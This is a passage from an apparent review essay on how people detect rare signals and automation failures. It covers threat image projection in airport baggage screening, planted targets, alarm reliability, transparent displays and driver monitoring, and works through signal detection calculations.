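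*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, then tested longer sessions at a working airport. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group detected 85.5% of the threat images the airport had planted in the X-rays, and the second 85.7%. With groups this small, the true difference could be about four percentage points either way. Screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the results are better evidence for flexible breaks than for a fixed hour of screening.

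Detection fell over time when screeners had many images to inspect per minute, but not at average or low workloads. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. An airport could therefore limit shorter sessions to busy times. But differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date together, so selecting and training screeners may improve detection more than changing the timetable.

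### Planting signals

Airports use threat image projection partly because real threats are so rare. The software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener straight afterwards that the threat was fictional. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, these fictional threats make signals more common, give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and let the airport measure how well each person detects threats. In the four-month study, about 2% of images contained a fictional threat.

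Planting threats also makes it practical to give screeners feedback, because the right answer is already known. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking identity documents, points out that screeners can't get feedback on every decision at work, since they are needed precisely because the right answer isn't known. Feedback alone did not eliminate the prevalence effect in that study. It shifted people's criterion further when matching and non-matching documents were unequally common, as expected from the meta-analysis of visual search.

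In theory, planted signals help because they loosen the criterion, which also raises false alarms. Take the ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who considers all errors equally bad, and suppose that 100 of 10,000 bags contain a real threat. Adding 1,000 bags with planted threats raises the prevalence from 1% to 10%. If the observer can't tell planted threats from real ones, the best criterion for the new mixture is lower, with these results for the original 10,000 bags:

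| | Nothing planted | 1,000 threats planted |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence the observer experiences | 1% | 10% |
| Real threats missed, of 100 | 51 | 22 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 harmless bags | 12 | 127 |

The observer detects 29 more real threats but searches 115 more harmless bags, about four for each extra threat. This is worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The observer also has to inspect 1,000 more images. If real threats were far rarer than 1%, the observer's criterion would depend almost entirely on the planted threats, so the method could still work for very rare signals.

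Experiments have found that adding artificial signals can help people detect real ones, but they have not always found a drawback. In a two-hour monitoring task with 82 students, real signals made up 2% of events and artificial signals another 8%. Students detected more of the real signals when the artificial ones looked identical to them.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets in four visual search experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary pictures contained one. The researchers added 50 pictures, a sixth of the total, and gave feedback after each of these. Some students saw the added pictures together halfway through, with a T in half of them, a method that Wolfe and colleagues had found to work. Others saw them scattered among the ordinary pictures, with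 a T in all 50. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary pictures while false alarms stayed below about 2%, but people took 8% longer to decide that a picture had no T.

In the third experiment, 32 people looked for a T or an O while a camera tracked their eyes. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, so misses fell by about a quarter. Because false alarms did not reliably rise, Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets had not changed the criterion. This argument alone is weak when false alarms are so rare. If the false-alarm rate had started at 1%, a looser criterion that produced the same gain in detection would have raised it to only 1.8%, about one extra false alarm per person.

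The eye tracking is better evidence. People less often missed a target because they had never looked at it, but they were no better at recognising the targets they did look at. They looked first at shapes that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often, and didn't inspect more items before giving up. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain it.

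Planted signals may help people find only the kinds of signal that are planted. In the second experiment, with 160 people, the researchers varied the proportion of Ts and Os among the planted targets. The more often they planted a letter, the more people's detection of it improved, and detection of a letter they never planted did not improve. An airport that plants guns and knives may therefore do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar bomb. Similarly, practice with altitude faults may not prepare a pilot for a heading fault.

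Training people to recognise what is normal might help them detect unfamiliar threats. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned 14 kinds of harmless item instead of a list of threats and could then search simulated baggage effectively.

### Other remedies for rare signals

In 2012 Schwark and colleagues sometimes told people that they had missed a target when there was none. This made targets seem more common, and people detected more of them. But false feedback can also increase false alarms, and an employer who used it would teach staff to doubt correct decisions. Planting signals also makes signals seem more common, but it doesn't require lying to staff about which decisions were wrong.

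In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), Taylor and colleagues had people pick the item most similar to the target in every picture, whether or not a target was present. They detected no prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. But this "similarity search" leaves someone with an item to check in every picture, and at a prevalence of 1%, 99 of every 100 selected items would be harmless. Becker and colleagues report that when Gillies and Kosovicheva had people pick the most similar item and then decide whether it was a target, the prevalence effect returned in the second decision. The strategy gets people to look at the right item, but they still need a good criterion for deciding whether to report it.

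Several simpler methods have failed. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers showed people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, made them wait before answering, or showed them one half of the picture at a time. None of these methods removed the effect. Having two people search the same picture reduced the effect in one study but not in another, and it doubles the labour.

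### Letting people see the automation fail

Planting failures in training could also reduce complacency. In the simulated space capsule, people who had seen the diagnostic aid fail in training were less likely to rely on it without checking. But the coding experiment gave slight evidence that people's extra care after a visible failure wore off once the agent got a single task right. Operators may therefore need to see failures repeatedly, for example in regular simulator sessions.

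Another option is to vary the automation's reliability. In the 1992 experiment, people who worked with software whose reliability alternated detected more than 80% of its failures after the first few blocks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people and software together also detected more malfunctions when reliability varied, especially after the software stopped working altogether.

It still isn't sensible to degrade good software to make people supervise it more carefully. The alternating software missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions every ten minutes, while the better constant software missed two. If people catch 80% of the 4.5, 0.9 go undetected. The better software would leave more undetected only if people missed more than 45% of its two failures. For automation that almost never fails, adding real failures would nearly always do more harm than good.

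### Taking turns with the automation

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the machine and the person as conditions change, in the hope of reducing workload while keeping the operator's skills and involvement. The 1992 report also describes an experiment on this with 24 young adults and the same three flight tasks. For 18 of them, software took over one task for ten minutes, between ten-minute periods of fully manual work. The other six had no automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task during the middle ten minutes. Everyone went through the sequence four times.

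People tracked better while software handled another task, and they monitored the gauges better while software handled the tracking or fuel task. These benefits shrank with practice. When people took back the automated task, they did it about as well as before, but six people per task is too few to rule out a moderate loss, and ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade.

People were worse at supervising the automated task. The software occasionally made small errors, such as letting the target drift, and at the end of a block people had to report any they had noticed. They reported 50% of the errors in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They may have noticed some of the others but forgotten them by the time they reported. The experiment did not compare how well people detected errors before and after a period of manual control, so it can't show that taking turns reduces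 missed failures. The best support for that idea in the older work is Kessel and Wickens's finding that people who had controlled a system were better at noticing changes in it when they later only watched.

### Leaving part of the task to the operator

A designer can also leave the operator permanently in charge of part of the task. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. Some people steered the arm themselves, guided by a line that showed the correct path, while others supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly through hours of practice and six trials. On the seventh, it had the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table.

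The autopilot gave the best results when the line was correct and the worst when it was wrong. The line alone improved performance less, but did little harm when it was wrong. Keeping the operator involved therefore meant giving up part of the benefit of automation on every ordinary trial. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how much damage a failure does.

### Showing what the automation is doing

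Wickens argues that designers could avoid this trade-off with transparent displays, which show the operator what the automation is doing and why, or the raw data it is using. In a second experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Everyone had the usual view from above, and half also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes.

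The side view helped a little while the aid was right and a lot when it first failed. Controllers who had it also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. At least in this task, then, the display reduced the harm from the failure while keeping the benefit of the aid. However, the ordinary screen did little to help controllers picture conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft. The side view may therefore have helped by supplying the information needed to check the advice rather than by revealing the aid's reasoning.

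That distinction may explain why results with AI agents have been mixed. Listing an agent's assumptions hardly improved people's accuracy, but people refused more unsafe requests when shown the user's instructions and a log of the agent's steps. A display seems most useful when it gives people independent evidence to compare with the machine's answer, while an explanation of the answer can make a mistake sound reasonable.

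### Alarms that are usually false

An alarm can take over the watch, so that a person only has to respond when it sounds. The difficulty is that even a very good alarm is usually wrong when failures are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of failures and sounds in 1% of normal cases, and that one case in 1,000 is a failure. In 100,000 cases:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 99 |
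| Normal cases | 99,900 | 999 |
| All cases | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. To make half of the alarms real without missing more failures, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%.

Even so, the alarm is valuable if someone checks every time it sounds. The person then inspects about 1,100 cases instead of 100,000, and 9% of them are failures instead of 0.1%. If the person's evidence is independent of the alarm's, the ideal observer with a d′ of 3 would miss 23% of the failures that trigger an alarm and catch 76 of the 100 failures overall, compared with about 21 without the alarm. But if people responded to only 9% of alarms, chosen at random, they would catch about nine failures.

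People respond less to alarms that are often false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is turning to other work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, and events the alarm misses reduce reliance. Designers usually accept more false alarms because they consider a miss worse.

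Wickens and Colcombe tested that choice with student pilots, who had to keep a cursor on target while an alert warned them about aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave false alarms for 10 of the 34 other aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold cut the misses to 4 but raised the false alarms to 16. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. Adding a middle level of warning for doubtful cases gave no overall benefit.

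The result supports accepting some false alarms, but conflicts were unrealistically common. More than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so 72% of the second alert's warnings were real. If only one aircraft in 1,000 had been on a collision course, about one in 500 of the same alert's warnings would have been real, and pilots might well have ignored them.

Alarms and other cues also help only if they are reliable enough. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% accurate, even when they would do better to ignore it. But accuracy is a misleading standard when failures are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time. Alongside the 75% figure, Wickens and Colcombe give a d′ of about 1.35, which is a better guide because it accounts for both misses and false alarms.

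### Monitoring the driver

A car can also use a camera to watch the driver and sound an alert when the driver looks away from the road. In one respect this is easier than detecting the automation's failures, because inattention is much more common. If a driver looks away 5% of the time, and the system detects 99% of those moments and gives false alerts in 1% of the others, about 84% of its alerts would be correct.

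A camera could help in cases like the Tempe crash, where the operator was looking down at a phone. It is less useful when drivers are looking at the road but thinking about something else. Eye movements were only a weak guide to attention in the studies of autopilot supervisors and of programmers checking an agent's code. An alert that brings drivers' eyes back to the road also doesn't guarantee that they will understand the situation in time. To find out whether cameras reduce missed failures, researchers would have to measure how drivers respond to failures as well as where they look.

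### How rare were the signals in these tests?

Most tests of remedies used signals or failures far more common than those in real work:

| Remedy | Signals in the test |
|---|---|
| Two-minute rest (Helton and Russell) | 18% of events |
| Planted targets (Becker and colleagues, first experiment) | 10% of the ordinary pictures |
| Varying reliability (Parasuraman and colleagues) | 2 or 7 failures every ten minutes |
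| More sensitive alert (Wickens and Colcombe) | More than half of the aircraft |
| Longer screening sessions (Buser and colleagues) | Planted threats in about 2% of images |
| Side view of air traffic (Wickens) | A first failure after several blocks without one |

Of these studies, only the screening study took place during ordinary work. Its signal rate was realistic for an airport that plants threats, but its hit rates are for planted threats and may not hold for real ones. The study also had no group without planted threats, so it can't show how much planting helps. The test of the side view comes closest to the problem of a reliable machine that suddenly fails, but the controllers had worked with the aid for a few blocks, not months or years.
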